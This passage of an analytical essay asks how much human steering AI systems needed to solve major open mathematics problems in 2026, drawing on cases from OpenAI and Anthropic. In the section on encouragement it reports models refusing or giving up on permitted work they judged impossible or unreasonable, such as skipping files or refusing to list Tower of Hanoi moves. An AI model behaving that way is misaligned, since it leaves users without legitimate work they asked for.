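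Alpöge recognised that the result was related to an older argument by Sergei Stepanov. Stepanov had worked on a version of the Riemann hypothesis for function fields, which are number systems built from polynomials. In that setting, the hypothesis reduces to counting the solutions of an equation. His method was to construct a polynomial with a repeated zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree *d* has at most *d* zeros, counted with repetition, so if it vanishes *M* times at each of *N* solutions, then *N* is at most *d*/*M*. A higher *M*, called the multiplicity, gives a stronger bound for the same degree.

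OpenAI's result corresponded to Stepanov's argument without multiplicity, and Alpöge wanted to restore the multiplicity. There is no obvious way to do this with whole numbers. Mathematicians detect repeated zeros of a polynomial by differentiating it, and Alpöge says the equivalent for whole numbers would be something like differentiating them.

Alpöge guided Claude largely through an analogy. Alpöge was trying to combine two ideas that already worked together in a simpler "toy" setting, and looked for a place in the theory of the zeta function where the same combination might work. "I guided us to the right situation analogous to that toy setting," Alpöge writes in the statement that Mowshowitz quotes. The new setting used theta lifts, which turn functions with one kind of symmetry into functions with another. Each lift could do the job of one extra repetition of a zero. Drawing on ideas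 from the toy setting, the pair tried chaining the lifts, and Claude suggested a chain about √*X* lifts long for a sum over the primes up to *X*. Alpöge expected this suggestion alone to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", and counted tens of similar moments.

Alpöge writes that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." Claude took the lead roughly when the pair had obtained a multiplicity of two and could see that more lifts would raise it. From then on the argument depended on automorphic forms on higher-rank groups, a field Alpöge admits to not knowing well. Alpöge had Claude compile the timeline and could only paraphrase some of its entries. The decisive idea has at least three sources: OpenAI's October result, Alpöge's recognition of what it resembled, and Claude's suggestion of how long to make the chain. As in the fluid project, the number of human messages is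 unknown.

Alpöge released only a Lean proof, of about 17 million lines, because the written version ran to more than 250,000 pages. Checking a proof this large had only just become practical. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Anthropic's agents took 11 days in September to write a Lean version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and that by November the company could do it in 30 hours. This progress let Alpöge rely on an argument that no person had read in full.

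The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. Specialists had already vetted the formal statement, which was part of Lean's standard mathematical library. Dozens of people compiled the code, two comparison tools confirmed it proved exactly that statement, and several independently written checkers accepted it.

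*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that a separate check of all 175,187 files found no errors and no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms. On 25 November, Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version that proves the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than 1/200 the length of the original. Rubinstein confirmed it the next day. Human understanding of the proof has progressed more slowly. Rubinstein's 265-page guide, drafted with the help of three AI systems, still relies on thirteen hypotheses it does not prove.

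### Kinds of help

Another result about the zeta function, from August 2026, involved less human help. Jarred Sumner asked Claude to resolve the Riemann hypothesis. Claude couldn't, but according to Anthropic the attempt led to a new theorem as a by-product. At one point Sumner simply asked for another attempt, and Claude then ran about 60 copies of itself for a day and a half and explored the problem far more thoroughly. The resulting paper, which names Claude as its author (Claude, 2026), credits Sumner with posing the problem and guiding the investigation, and Claude with the argument and its verification. Alpöge and Ralph Furman, another mathematician at Anthropic, then studied the result, and another employee helped Claude produce a Lean version.

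The table compares this result with the three main cases. "Not described" means that the participants didn't mention that kind of help in their accounts, though they may have given it.

| Case | Clerical help | Encouragement | Choice of route | Mathematical ideas from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycles, odd sizes | Progress log, reminders, restarts | Not described | Not described | Not described |
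| Cycles, even sizes (Claude's unsuccessful attempts) | Not described | A request to continue | A faster solver | Not described |
| Theorem on the zeta function | Not described | A request to try again | Some guidance | Not described |
| Blow-up in the Euler equations | Not described | Not described | Using a smooth outside force | Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's construction |
| Riemann hypothesis | Not described | Not described | A setting that resembles a simpler proof | The analogy with Stepanov and a combination of two earlier ideas |

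Clerical help is the easiest to automate. Stappers's reminders always had the same content and came at predictable times, so a few lines of code could have sent them. Software also routinely restarts crashed sessions. Strictly speaking, none of this help was human steering, because it had no mathematical content. The odd case still isn't a single-prompt solution, because Stappers had to keep sending messages. But it is stronger support for the forecast than the number of messages suggests, because a slightly better scaffold could have made them unnecessary.

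Encouragement also contains no mathematics, so a program can prompt a model to try again as often as its owner will pay for. But the program has no way to decide when to stop, and would send the same message about a hopeless problem. Sumner had to judge, at least implicitly, that another attempt was worth the cost. This judgement matters less with a large enough budget, though people who run agents on hundreds of problems will still want to know which runs to extend.

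A person who chooses the strategy gives the model information about the problem. Suppose there are twenty plausible strategies, only one works, and a model needs a day to test each. A person who picks the right one at the start saves the model nine or ten days on average. More computation can make up for the lack of that help, as long as the right strategy is among those the model tries. In the fluid problem, the strategy was in published papers that a model could have read. But most experts considered the outside force unimportant, and a model that had learned their opinion might have ranked that strategy near the bottom.

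In the Riemann case, it is hard to judge whether a model would ever have produced the mathematical ideas without a person's help, because people and models took turns contributing. A model at OpenAI supplied a result, Alpöge saw what it resembled, and Claude developed the resemblance further than Alpöge could follow in detail. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a contrast that *Quanta* drew between Alpöge's months of expert-guided work and OpenAI's October release, in which most results came from a single prompt. The contrast is real, but Alpöge's work also began with a result from that release.

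### Whether the steering was necessary

Two days after Alpöge's announcement, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected to the belief that AI alone had proved the Riemann hypothesis. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) correctly points out that Alpöge did not just ask Claude to prove it and wait. He also concludes that, as far as he can tell, current AI could not have done it without a person, but the record of the collaboration can't establish that.

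A log of a guided run records what the model did after each message, but not what it would have done without the message. Helpful and superfluous messages can therefore look identical in the log. Mathematicians naturally point out a model's mistake as soon as they see it, so nobody finds out whether the model would have noticed it later. Some guidance may also do harm. Alpöge suspects that some of the choices built into the Riemann argument were strange and suboptimal, and expects much shorter proofs.

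Attempts at the same problem with less help would be better evidence. Two such attempts at the Riemann hypothesis both support Marcus. Sumner's request in August produced a different theorem. In September, according to an OpenAI statement quoted by Willison, the company set its agents to work on every open Millennium Prize problem, including the Riemann hypothesis, and the resolution it announced was of Navier–Stokes. However, both attempts came before OpenAI released the October result from which Alpöge started. An agent that had read that release might have done better, but nobody has reported such an attempt from the weeks before Alpöge finished.

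The fluid problem, by contrast, suggests that less steering can be enough. In the September run, which led to a public dispute with Buckmaster over priority, OpenAI gave groups of agents different versions of the problem statement. Within days, the agents had settled both the Navier–Stokes problem with a smooth force and the Euler problem without any force. This is the closest thing to a rerun of Buckmaster and Alpöge's project with less steering, but it wasn't a controlled comparison. OpenAI used a stronger, unreleased model and an enormous amount of computation, its staff had heard a rumour that someone had solved such a problem, and both teams relied on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's strategy. The result makes it unlikely that a model of that strength needed a year of expert guidance, but human ideas may still have been essential.

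Knuth's even case, a smaller piece of evidence, shows that steering does not guarantee success. Stappers gave Claude a hint about the solver, but Claude did not find a general construction. A program from a different model solved the problem two days later. Knuth doesn't record how much Ho guided that model, so the change of model may not fully explain the success.

A proper test would run the same model with the same budget but without the human messages. It would also need many repetitions, since one failure could be bad luck. The main obstacle is that once a solution is published, a newer model may have seen it in training, and any model with web access can look it up. The test therefore requires the original model without internet access.

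No one seems to have published a rerun of any of the three cases without a person steering the model. Probably only Anthropic could rerun the Riemann proof this way, and it would be very expensive. Other researchers could rerun Knuth's odd case cheaply, since Claude Opus 4.6 came out before Knuth's paper and the original session took about an hour. They could put the logging instruction in the first prompt, let software handle the reminders and restarts, and run the problem a hundred times.

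## Open problems solved from one prompt by one model

In other cases from 2026, a person sent only one message. In April, GPT-5.4 Pro solved Erdős problem 1196 from a single prompt by the amateur Liam Price. The problem concerns primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers, such as the primes, in which no member divides another. Erdős asked how large the sum of 1/(*a* log *a*) over the members *a* of such a set can be when every member is large.

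Price's lack of training makes the case more convincing in one way, because someone who doesn't know the field could hardly have put the decisive idea in the prompt. But one success doesn't show how often such attempts succeed. Many people give open problems to ChatGPT, and wrong proofs are rarely reported. OpenAI didn't publish a large set of results together with the number of problems it had tried until October.

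### The unit distance problem

In May, an OpenAI model settled a much better known problem, Erdős's question about how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Placing the points in a row, one unit apart, gives *n* − 1 such pairs. A square grid does better if it is scaled so that a distance occurring in many different directions equals one. The number of pairs then grows slightly faster than *n*, as a power of *n* whose exponent falls towards 1 as *n* increases. Erdős conjectured in 1946 that no arrangement could do essentially better. The model disproved this by finding arrangements of arbitrarily many points for which the exponent stays above 1 by a fixed amount.

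Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* describes the construction. The model started with a lattice of points in a higher-dimensional space, whose special symmetries help place many pairs of points at the same distance. It then found a way to flatten the lattice onto the plane. The resulting pattern looks nothing like a grid and is too complicated to draw, even for a few points.

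People seem only to have chosen the problems and checked the answer. According to OpenAI's statement, quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, the company evaluated a new general-purpose model "on a collection of Erdős problems". It had not trained the model specifically for mathematics or aimed it at this question. That fits Bubeck's remark that the solution involved no human input. Calculating a success rate would also require knowing how many problems were in the collection.

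In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then an OpenAI vice president, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to Erdős problems. He later deleted the post because the model had only located solutions that mathematicians had already published. OpenAI therefore had good reason to seek outside checks before the announcement, and it privately asked Daniel Litt, Will Sawin, Timothy Gowers and several other mathematicians to verify the proof. Sawin soon improved the construction. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* lists five papers that followed from the disproof, including one that refutes the sum-product conjecture for real numbers.

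Sceptics had often objected that the Erdős problems AI solved were neglected rather than hard. Feng and colleagues had concluded much the same from Aletheia's sweep of the collection. Thomas Bloom, who maintains the online database of Erdős problems, thought people were taking this too far and assuming that nobody had seriously tried any of them. According to vzocca's *A Discovery by Accident?*, Bloom published a list of ten notable Erdős problems on 16 April and included the unit distance problem because it had resisted intensive study. OpenAI announced the disproof five weeks later.

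In a comment quoted in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines*, Bloom then gave another explanation for the model's success, writing that AI often gets its most surprising results by "persevering down the paths that a human may have dismissed", with great patience and a wide knowledge of techniques. If that is right, the problem was hard, but people had neglected the route that worked. An expert guiding the model towards routes that looked promising might have steered it away from this one.

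### The Jacobian conjecture

The Jacobian conjecture, which was settled in July, is about polynomial maps. Such a map takes a point (*x*, *y*, *z*) to a new point whose coordinates are polynomials in *x*, *y* and *z*. Its Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches or shrinks volume near each point. If the map has a polynomial inverse, this determinant must be a nonzero constant. The conjecture was that the converse also holds, so that every polynomial map whose determinant is a nonzero constant has a polynomial inverse.

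Anthropic's model Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions. The counterexample extends to every higher dimension by adding coordinates that the map leaves unchanged. Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that it is extremely quick to verify but that a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find it. To verify it, one can calculate the map's Jacobian determinant and show that the map sends two different points to the same place.

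This kind of problem suits a model that works alone, because the model can recognise a correct answer without an outside grader. But checking the counterexample doesn't reveal how many messages a person typed. Without the prompt and a log of the work, the counterexample is better evidence that a model can find one than that it needs little help.

### Ten results in August

On 1 August OpenAI announced ten results from an internal version of Astra, a model it released in September as GPT-6 Astra, according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026). All ten were on problems open for at least a decade. One concerns groups of people in which every pair is linked by one of several colours. With two colours, any group of six must contain three people whose links all have the same colour. The model proved that as the number of colours grows, the group size needed to guarantee such a trio grows faster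 than any exponential function. Other results included a construction of non-sofic groups, which settled a central question in group theory, and new limits on how densely spheres can fill high-dimensional space.

The ten solutions were cheap for results of this quality, although accounts of the price differ. According to OpenAI's announcement, the tokens needed to find them cost roughly $2,000 in total at the prices it charged for its Sol model. Willison (2026), writing on the day of the release, reported less than $2,000 for each problem. The total was therefore somewhere between $2,000 and $20,000. Neither figure includes problems the model failed to solve.

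In a comment reprinted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Noam Brown wrote that OpenAI had tried other major problems without success, but hadn't spent much on each and could use far more test-time compute. Willison had noticed that OpenAI did not disclose how many problems it had spent money on without getting a solution. We can conclude that Astra sometimes solves such problems cheaply, but we can't tell how often.

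OpenAI attributes the mathematical arguments to the model, but its announcement doesn't include the prompts or the number of human messages. People used the same model to prepare the manuscripts, and then the model wrote Lean proofs. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026) reports that all ten results had Lean certificates and that none contained a "sorry", the word that marks an unproven step in Lean. Preparing a manuscript after the model has finished the argument isn't steering, so the ten results may be single-prompt solutions, but the announcement doesn't establish this.

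Nine days later, Anthropic published the theorem about the zeta function that came out of Jarred Sumner's request. It raised the share of the function's zeros proven to lie on Riemann's line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Sumner continued to guide the work after his first prompt, although Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) makes it look like a single-prompt case by opening with the instruction to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis.

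### The release of 6 October

OpenAI released its largest set of results on 6 October, in 722 manuscripts that it sorted into 372 results. All came from an internal model that it had not released. Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that most of them came from a single prompt to a single agent. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) gives the share as "almost all".

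OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that each result took, on average, as much computation as roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, though the elapsed time may differ. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly converts this to 1 to 20 million tokens and $100 to $1,000. By comparison, the successful group in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort had about 10,000 agents running at once and took 88 hours to reach a proposed solution, according to *Revisiting my master's thesis with AI* (Shepherd, 2026).

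Several of the October results answered questions that had shaped whole fields.

**The Unique Games Conjecture.** A unique game is a puzzle with many variables, each of which can take one of *k* values. Each constraint links two variables, and for any value of one, only one value of the other satisfies the constraint. If some assignment satisfies every constraint, it is easy to find, because guessing one variable determines all those connected to it. The puzzle becomes much harder when almost all the constraints can hold at once, but not all. In 2002 Subhash Khot conjectured that for large enough *k*, it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles in which 99% of the constraints can hold at once from those in which at most 1% can, and likewise for percentages even closer to 100 and 0. NP-hard means at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

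The conjecture matters because it limits how closely efficient algorithms can approximate the best solutions to many optimisation problems. One such problem is dividing a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. A method from 1995 always achieves at least 87.8% of the maximum, and if the conjecture is true, guaranteeing a higher percentage is NP-hard. OpenAI's model proved the conjecture, and the release includes a Lean certificate. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for many years, described the method in messages quoted in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026). The proof uses a new error-correcting code with a recursive construction, which differs from the two codes that Moshkovitz names as familiar.

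**Randomness and memory.** The model proved that coin flips are never essential for algorithms with so little memory that they can store only a few positions in their input. Complexity theorists write this as L = BPL. Coin flips help such an algorithm test whether two points in a network of two-way links are connected. It follows random links from the first point and checks whether it reaches the second. In 2005 Omer Reingold found a way to do this task without coin flips. Aaronson notes that few experts doubted L = BPL, although a whole community had been trying to prove it.

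**Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions.** The equation *y*² = *x*³ − 2 has a solution in whole numbers, *x* = 3 and *y* = 5. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a whole-number solution. They didn't know whether the same was true for solutions in fractions. One plan was to extend the 1970 result to fractions by finding a formula of a certain kind that picks out the whole numbers among them, but nobody could find one. According to Leech and colleagues, the model's 62-page proof that no algorithm exists for fractions doesn't use such a formula. But the proof relies on two other new results from the same release, so an error in either would undermine it.

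### How often the model succeeded

OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. The table combines that number with the percentages that Leech and colleagues report.

| Outcome | Approximate number | Share of the 372 results | Share of the 4,000 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any published result | 372 | 100% | 9% |
| Full solution | 234 | 63% | 6% |
| Solution of special cases | 100 | 27% | 2.5% |
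| Complete Lean proof | 156 | 42% | 4% |

The remaining tenth of the results were progress of some other kind. One example, listed in *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026), is a valuable partial result on how many colours are needed to paint the plane so that no two points one unit apart have the same colour. The answer was known to be five, six or seven, and the model ruled out five.

The number of full solutions with complete Lean proofs is harder to work out because the categories overlap. If 63% of the results are full solutions and 42% have complete Lean proofs, then between 5% and 42% are both, so the model produced computer-checked full solutions to between 0.5% and 4% of the problems.

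A 6% success rate is extraordinary for major open problems, but a single prompt about any one of them will probably fail. The cost of a solution must also include the failures. If each failed problem used as much computation as the average success, the 4,000 problems took about 12,000 hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, or 51 hours per full solution. At the prices Leech and colleagues estimate, those 51 hours cost between $1,700 and $17,000. The true figure could be higher or lower, because OpenAI's average covers only the problems that produced results, and the model may have stopped early on hopeless problems or spent longer on them.

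Leech and colleagues point out that 9% is less than the 45% in an earlier OpenAI announcement. This isn't necessarily a decline, because a rate depends on who selected the problems, how hard they are, and what counts as a result. The two figures can be compared only if the 45% was measured on a similar set. Similarly, the improvement from Aletheia's rate of less than 2% to 6% on these problems may be greater than it appears, because Aletheia's problems included many obscure ones.

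In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Henry Wilton complained that OpenAI had not shared how it selected problems or how often its attempts failed. The figure of 4,000 lets us calculate a failure rate for the whole set, but we would also need to know how OpenAI assembled the set and how many times it ran each prompt. If the model had ten attempts at every problem, the chance that one prompt leads to a full solution could be well below 6%.

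### The zero-free strip

The result that drew the most attention is an exception to the single-prompt account. Mathematicians already knew that the zeros in the Riemann hypothesis have real part between 0 and 1, which places them in a vertical strip of the complex plane with Riemann's line at its centre. Before October, they could exclude zeros only from a thin region at the strip's edge that narrows further up. The model proved that none of these zeros has real part above 7/8 or, by symmetry, below 1/8. The number of primes below *x* therefore differs from the standard estimate by at most roughly *x* to the power 7/8.

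Mathematicians call this the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) that most consequences of the full hypothesis already follow from it. Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology described the proof as a surprising combination of well-known ideas. Some of the techniques came from Radziwiłł and Dunn, and they and other number theorists worked through the argument within two weeks. The proof also has a Lean version, whose nine-line statement uses the standard library's definition of the zeta function.

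According to OpenAI's notes on the release, which Leech and colleagues cite, this result did not come from the standard procedure. Leech and colleagues infer from this that it needed far more than three hours of computation. Their inference is plausible but leaves several possibilities open. One agent may have worked for much longer, which would support most versions of the forecast. Many agents may have shared the work, which would support only the version about human steering. Or a person may have guided the search, which would support none of them. Without a description of the procedure, the result can't count as a single-prompt solution. Alpöge's proof of the full Riemann hypothesis superseded it about six weeks later.

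### Errors and repairs

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts less than a day after the release. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces all three withdrawals to one sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. By 10 October, Leech and colleagues had counted 14 more proofs that had needed repairs, which they consider normal for advanced mathematics. In total, 17 of the 722 manuscripts, or just over 2%, were withdrawn or needed repairs.

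That share could rise as people read more of the proofs. OpenAI warned in notes quoted by Fortnow that some of the results without Lean proofs "could have issues". More than half of the 372 results had no complete Lean proof at the time. For those that did, Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Checking this is easy for a nine-line statement about the zeta function, but harder when the formal version needs many new definitions.

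If a model repairs its proof after a person points out a gap, the result does not count as a single-prompt solution. A few such cases would barely change the overall rate, but they would matter more for a particular famous problem, where the repair might be the hardest step.

Many of the papers are also badly written. Moshkovitz told Aaronson that the Unique Games paper was "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help", and that its citations were often irrelevant and confusing. The paper drew on earlier work without explaining how that work could apply despite known impossibility results. OpenAI has promised better citations and exposition in future releases. Poor citations make it harder to tell how much of a solution was new, but they don't make a proof less autonomous, since human mathematicians use published ideas too. In *Proofs and Prompts*, Roman Sauer recognised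 a favourite technique from ergodic theory, along with two papers that build on it, in the model's solutions to two very different problems. Sauer called those solutions "deeply creative".

### What the prompts contained

OpenAI published prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the 372 results. Leech and colleagues object to calling these summaries reasoning traces. For the other 362 results, readers have to trust OpenAI's claim that each came from a single prompt.

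A single prompt can contain a lot of help. An expert quoted in Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* said that most of the prompt OpenAI published for the cycle double cover conjecture was there to make the model put in enough effort. The prompt also included an instruction to divide the work among up to 64 agents. Someone who writes such instructions has built part of a scaffold in plain English, even if the system needs no further messages.

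Hints hidden in the prompts are unlikely to explain most of the October release, because writing a decisive mathematical idea into each of 4,000 prompts would have required new ideas about thousands of major problems. Most of the prompts were probably similar, with a statement of the problem and some general instructions. This argument doesn't cover the most famous results, on which OpenAI's mathematicians could have spent more time. The typical result is still good evidence for the weakest version of the forecast, in which people stop steering the work.

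There is less evidence for the stronger versions of the claim. The release involved a single agent, which counts against the idea that hard problems always need a team of specialised agents. But that agent may still have had tools and standing instructions designed by engineers, and the published totals don't separate their contribution from the model's. The token usage is evidence against the version in which one uninterrupted call is enough. Solutions used an average of 1 to 20 million tokens, many times the 256,000 that a typical context window holds. Unless the internal model had a much larger window, or many of those tokens came from parallel attempts, the average solution needed more than one call.

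Other researchers can't settle these questions by running the model themselves. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that an independent advisory group of mathematicians had asked AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models. OpenAI followed much of the group's advice about publication but rejected this request, saying that such tests help it develop tools for science faster. It also said it was working towards a responsible release of the model. After a release, outsiders could repeat the ten published prompts, although a version trained after October may have had the solutions in its training data.

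### Neglected problems and neglected routes

The October release is also the best test so far of the objection that AI only solves problems nobody has seriously tried. Xiaolei Wu, a group theorist, found almost all the major open problems in the field on the list. Wu had tried many times, without success, to solve one of them with ChatGPT: whether Thompson's group *F* is amenable. The internal model proved that it isn't. Both models had the same literature to draw on, so the difference probably came from a stronger model, a larger budget or a better prompt.

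The histories of individual researchers are further evidence that these problems had not been neglected. Moshkovitz had spent much of a career on the Unique Games Conjecture. Jake Boggan, a former graph theorist, wrote in a comment that Willison reprinted of spending thousands of hours over 24 years on Barnette's conjecture, which asks whether certain networks always contain a route that visits every point once and returns to the start. The release included a proof of that conjecture.

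The model's apparently higher success rate on important problems gives broader support. Leech and colleagues report that the apparent proofs include 90 problems from a list of the 500 most important open problems, as ranked by AI systems. The model's rate on that list was therefore at least 18%, even if OpenAI gave it all 500. Its rate on the other problems in the set, which numbered at least 3,500, was at most about 8%. If the model had mostly been solving obscure questions, we would expect a lower rate on the important ones. The ranking may reflect fame more than difficulty, though, and famous problems have a larger literature for a model to use.

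A subtler version of the objection, that some of these problems only seemed hard, still stands. An expert quoted in *Scientific American*'s report on the cycle double cover proof expects models to keep finding easy solutions to supposedly hard problems. Once a problem is known to be difficult, people may stop looking for simple arguments, so it keeps its reputation. Dunn's description of the zeta proof as a synthesis of known ideas fits this explanation, as does Bloom's account of patience in pursuing unpromising paths. The Unique Games proof fits less well because its code is new and strange.

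This affects how far the October rate will apply to other problems. If many of the successes were overlooked combinations of existing ideas, the first model good enough to find them would solve a large number at once, and later models would face a harder remainder. Many of the roughly 3,600 problems without results may need ideas that no published paper contains. But models are improving, and the October average of three hours was short. A second run on the same 4,000 problems with a newer model would show which effect is larger.

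### The invariant subspace problem

On 2 December Anthropic posted a solution to another very well-known problem, the invariant subspace problem. An operator on a space is a rule that moves its vectors while preserving addition and scaling. An invariant subspace is a part of the space that the operator never moves anything out of. The zero vector and the whole space are trivial examples. In a finite-dimensional complex space with at least two dimensions, every operator also has a nontrivial one, because some nonzero vector stays on its own line, and that line is invariant. In infinite dimensions such a vector need not exist. The problem asks whether every bounded operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space, the setting used in quantum mechanics, has a nontrivial closed invariant subspace.

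*Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) describes a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that answers the problem in the negative by constructing an operator with no nontrivial closed invariant subspace. An internal Anthropic model found the argument, the company's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

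A five-page proof fits into one context window, so this problem is a better candidate for the strongest version of the forecast than the Riemann hypothesis, with its 250,000 pages. But the proof's length doesn't show how many calls, agents or human messages it took to find. Claude's signature doesn't show this either, since Claude was also the named author of the August paper that Sumner guided.

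## Open problems solved by many agents after one launch

In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra proved the cycle double cover conjecture, and OpenAI published the three-page proof and the full prompt. OpenAI reports that no human helped with the mathematics after the launch, but as many as 64 agents worked on the single request at once.

The conjecture is about graphs, which are sets of points joined by edges. A bridge is an edge whose removal splits part of a graph in two. In the 1970s several mathematicians guessed that any graph without bridges has a collection of cycles, or closed loops, that covers every edge exactly twice. This is easy to prove for graphs that can be drawn on paper without crossing edges, but harder for others. In the simplest drawings, the boundaries of the regions form such a collection, because each edge lies between two regions.

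OpenAI's *A proof of the cycle double cover conjecture* only needs to prove the conjecture for graphs in which three edges meet at every point. For these, an older theorem gives each edge a label of three binary digits, not all zero, so that the labels at any point add up to zero without carrying. The model replaced each label with a pair of three-digit binary strings that differ by that label. It chose the pairs so that, at each point, any given string appears on two edges or on none. The edges that carry a given string therefore form separate cycles. Every edge carries two strings, so the cycles for all eight strings together cover each edge twice. The hard part is making the pair chosen at one end of an edge match the pair chosen at the other. This reduces to a system of linear equations, which the model proved always has a solution.

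The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem* quotes Thomas Bloom, who called the proof "very nice" and thought someone could have found it in the 1980s. He traced the proof's core ideas to a 1983 paper that OpenAI's paper does not cite. As with the unit distance problem, Bloom credited the model's persistence, since a person might have tried the obvious labelling, seen it fail and moved on.

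### A scaffold written in English

The table sorts the instructions in OpenAI's *Prompt used for “A proof of the cycle double cover conjecture”* by whether they would have to change for a different problem. Instructions that would change are task information, and those that anyone could reuse are mostly scaffold.

| Instruction | Reusable for another problem? | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions and the exact statement to prove | No | Task information |
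| Partial results that do not count | No | Task information |
| Errors to look for in a draft proof | No | Task information for a checking routine |
| Assume that a complete proof exists | Yes | A guess about the answer |
| Use up to 64 agents, most of them unaware of the favoured approach | Yes | Scaffold |
| Keep a register of approaches and mark stalled ones as blocked | Yes | Scaffold |
| Have some agents attack every candidate proof | Yes | Scaffold |
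| Keep starting new rounds, for at least eight hours | Yes | Scaffold |
| Do not search for a solution or for the conjecture's status | Yes | Scaffold |

About two-thirds of the prompt is reusable text on the division of labour, the search strategy and the checking routine. Nobody would need to write this text if the stronger version of the forecast were true. The prompt also refers to "multiagent v2", ordinary software that evidently starts the agents and connects them.

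None of the task information reveals the proof. The part that draws most on expert knowledge is the list of errors found in proofs of this kind, which includes treating a closed route that uses an edge twice as a cycle, creating bridges when simplifying a graph, and assuming an equivalent conjecture. The list doesn't suggest how to construct a correct proof.

The instruction to assume that a proof exists is harder to classify. Nobody at OpenAI could have known that the conjecture was true, so the writer was gambling. The instruction spared the agents from dividing their effort between proof and disproof, but if the conjecture had been false, they would have spent their time on an impossible task, and the pressure to return a complete proof might have encouraged them to accept a bad one.

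The prompt allows the model to report its best partial derivation if no proof passes checking, but contradicts this a few lines later by forbidding any partial result. The agents finished in just under an hour, despite the eight-hour minimum. OpenAI has not published runs without these instructions, so we can't tell which of them mattered. It also hasn't disclosed how many times it ran the prompt, or how many other conjectures it tried something similar on.

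### Why models needed encouragement

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that most of the prompt was there to get enough effort out of the model. Many mathematicians have found that a model asked for a new proof often cites the failure of earlier human attempts and stops. A model asked to prove a famous conjecture can accurately reply that the conjecture is open, and the ban on checking its status rules out that reply.

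In *AI models need moral support to make discoveries*, Goedecke (2026) blames models' mistaken estimates of their own abilities. Early programming agents, asked to review every file in a project, would look at a few and decide the request was unreasonable. DeepSeek-R1 refused to write out the 1,023 moves that solve a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle because it judged this impossible by hand, though a model can easily generate a thousand moves. Goedecke thinks models learned such limits from people, and that developers had mostly removed them for routine work by the end of 2025.

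Most attempts at major open problems fail, even with the best models, so a model that has made no progress usually has good reason to stop. An instruction to work for eight hours gives the model information it otherwise lacks about how much its user is willing to spend on a small chance of success. This would be useful even to a model that could assess its own abilities perfectly.

Models still needed encouraging prompts in the summer of 2026. Anthropic had Claude Mythos look for new attacks on AES, a widely used encryption standard. Goedecke says someone checked in every few hours to ask it to keep looking for something important. Willison reports that the work cost $100,000 in tokens and quotes a prompt that rejected "low hanging fruit". Jarred Sumner, whose request led to the August theorem on the zeta function, is not a mathematician and mostly sent encouragement, according to the software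 vendor MindStudio.

Dent reported that most of OpenAI's results in October came from a single prompt, so for those results nobody had to return to the conversation to encourage the model. Some of the prompts may have demanded persistence, so the model may still need encouragement at the start of the run. Goedecke expects this need to disappear as reports of AI discoveries enter the training data and models learn that such problems are within reach. That seems likely, and even if it doesn't happen, a sentence that works for every problem is very little scaffolding to add.

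### The Navier–Stokes run

In September OpenAI used a far larger system on the equations of fluid motion. According to OpenAI, its researchers heard a rumour on 1 September that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved. They had been training a new internal model since 28 August. They tried it on all six of the prize problems then open, a few other important problems they have not named, and some easier ones.

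The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. They worked in groups of different sizes and could message others in their group. For Navier–Stokes, some groups tried to prove that smooth flows stay smooth and others tried to prove that they can break down, so OpenAI did not have to guess the answer as it had in July. OpenAI has not disclosed how many groups there were or how the agents in each group divided the work. More is known about Anthropic's smaller effort on the zeta function. ZenML's *Multi-Agent AI System for Advanced Mathematical Research and Proof Generation* (2026) describes how Claude's agents sorted themselves into idea generators, validators and paper writers.

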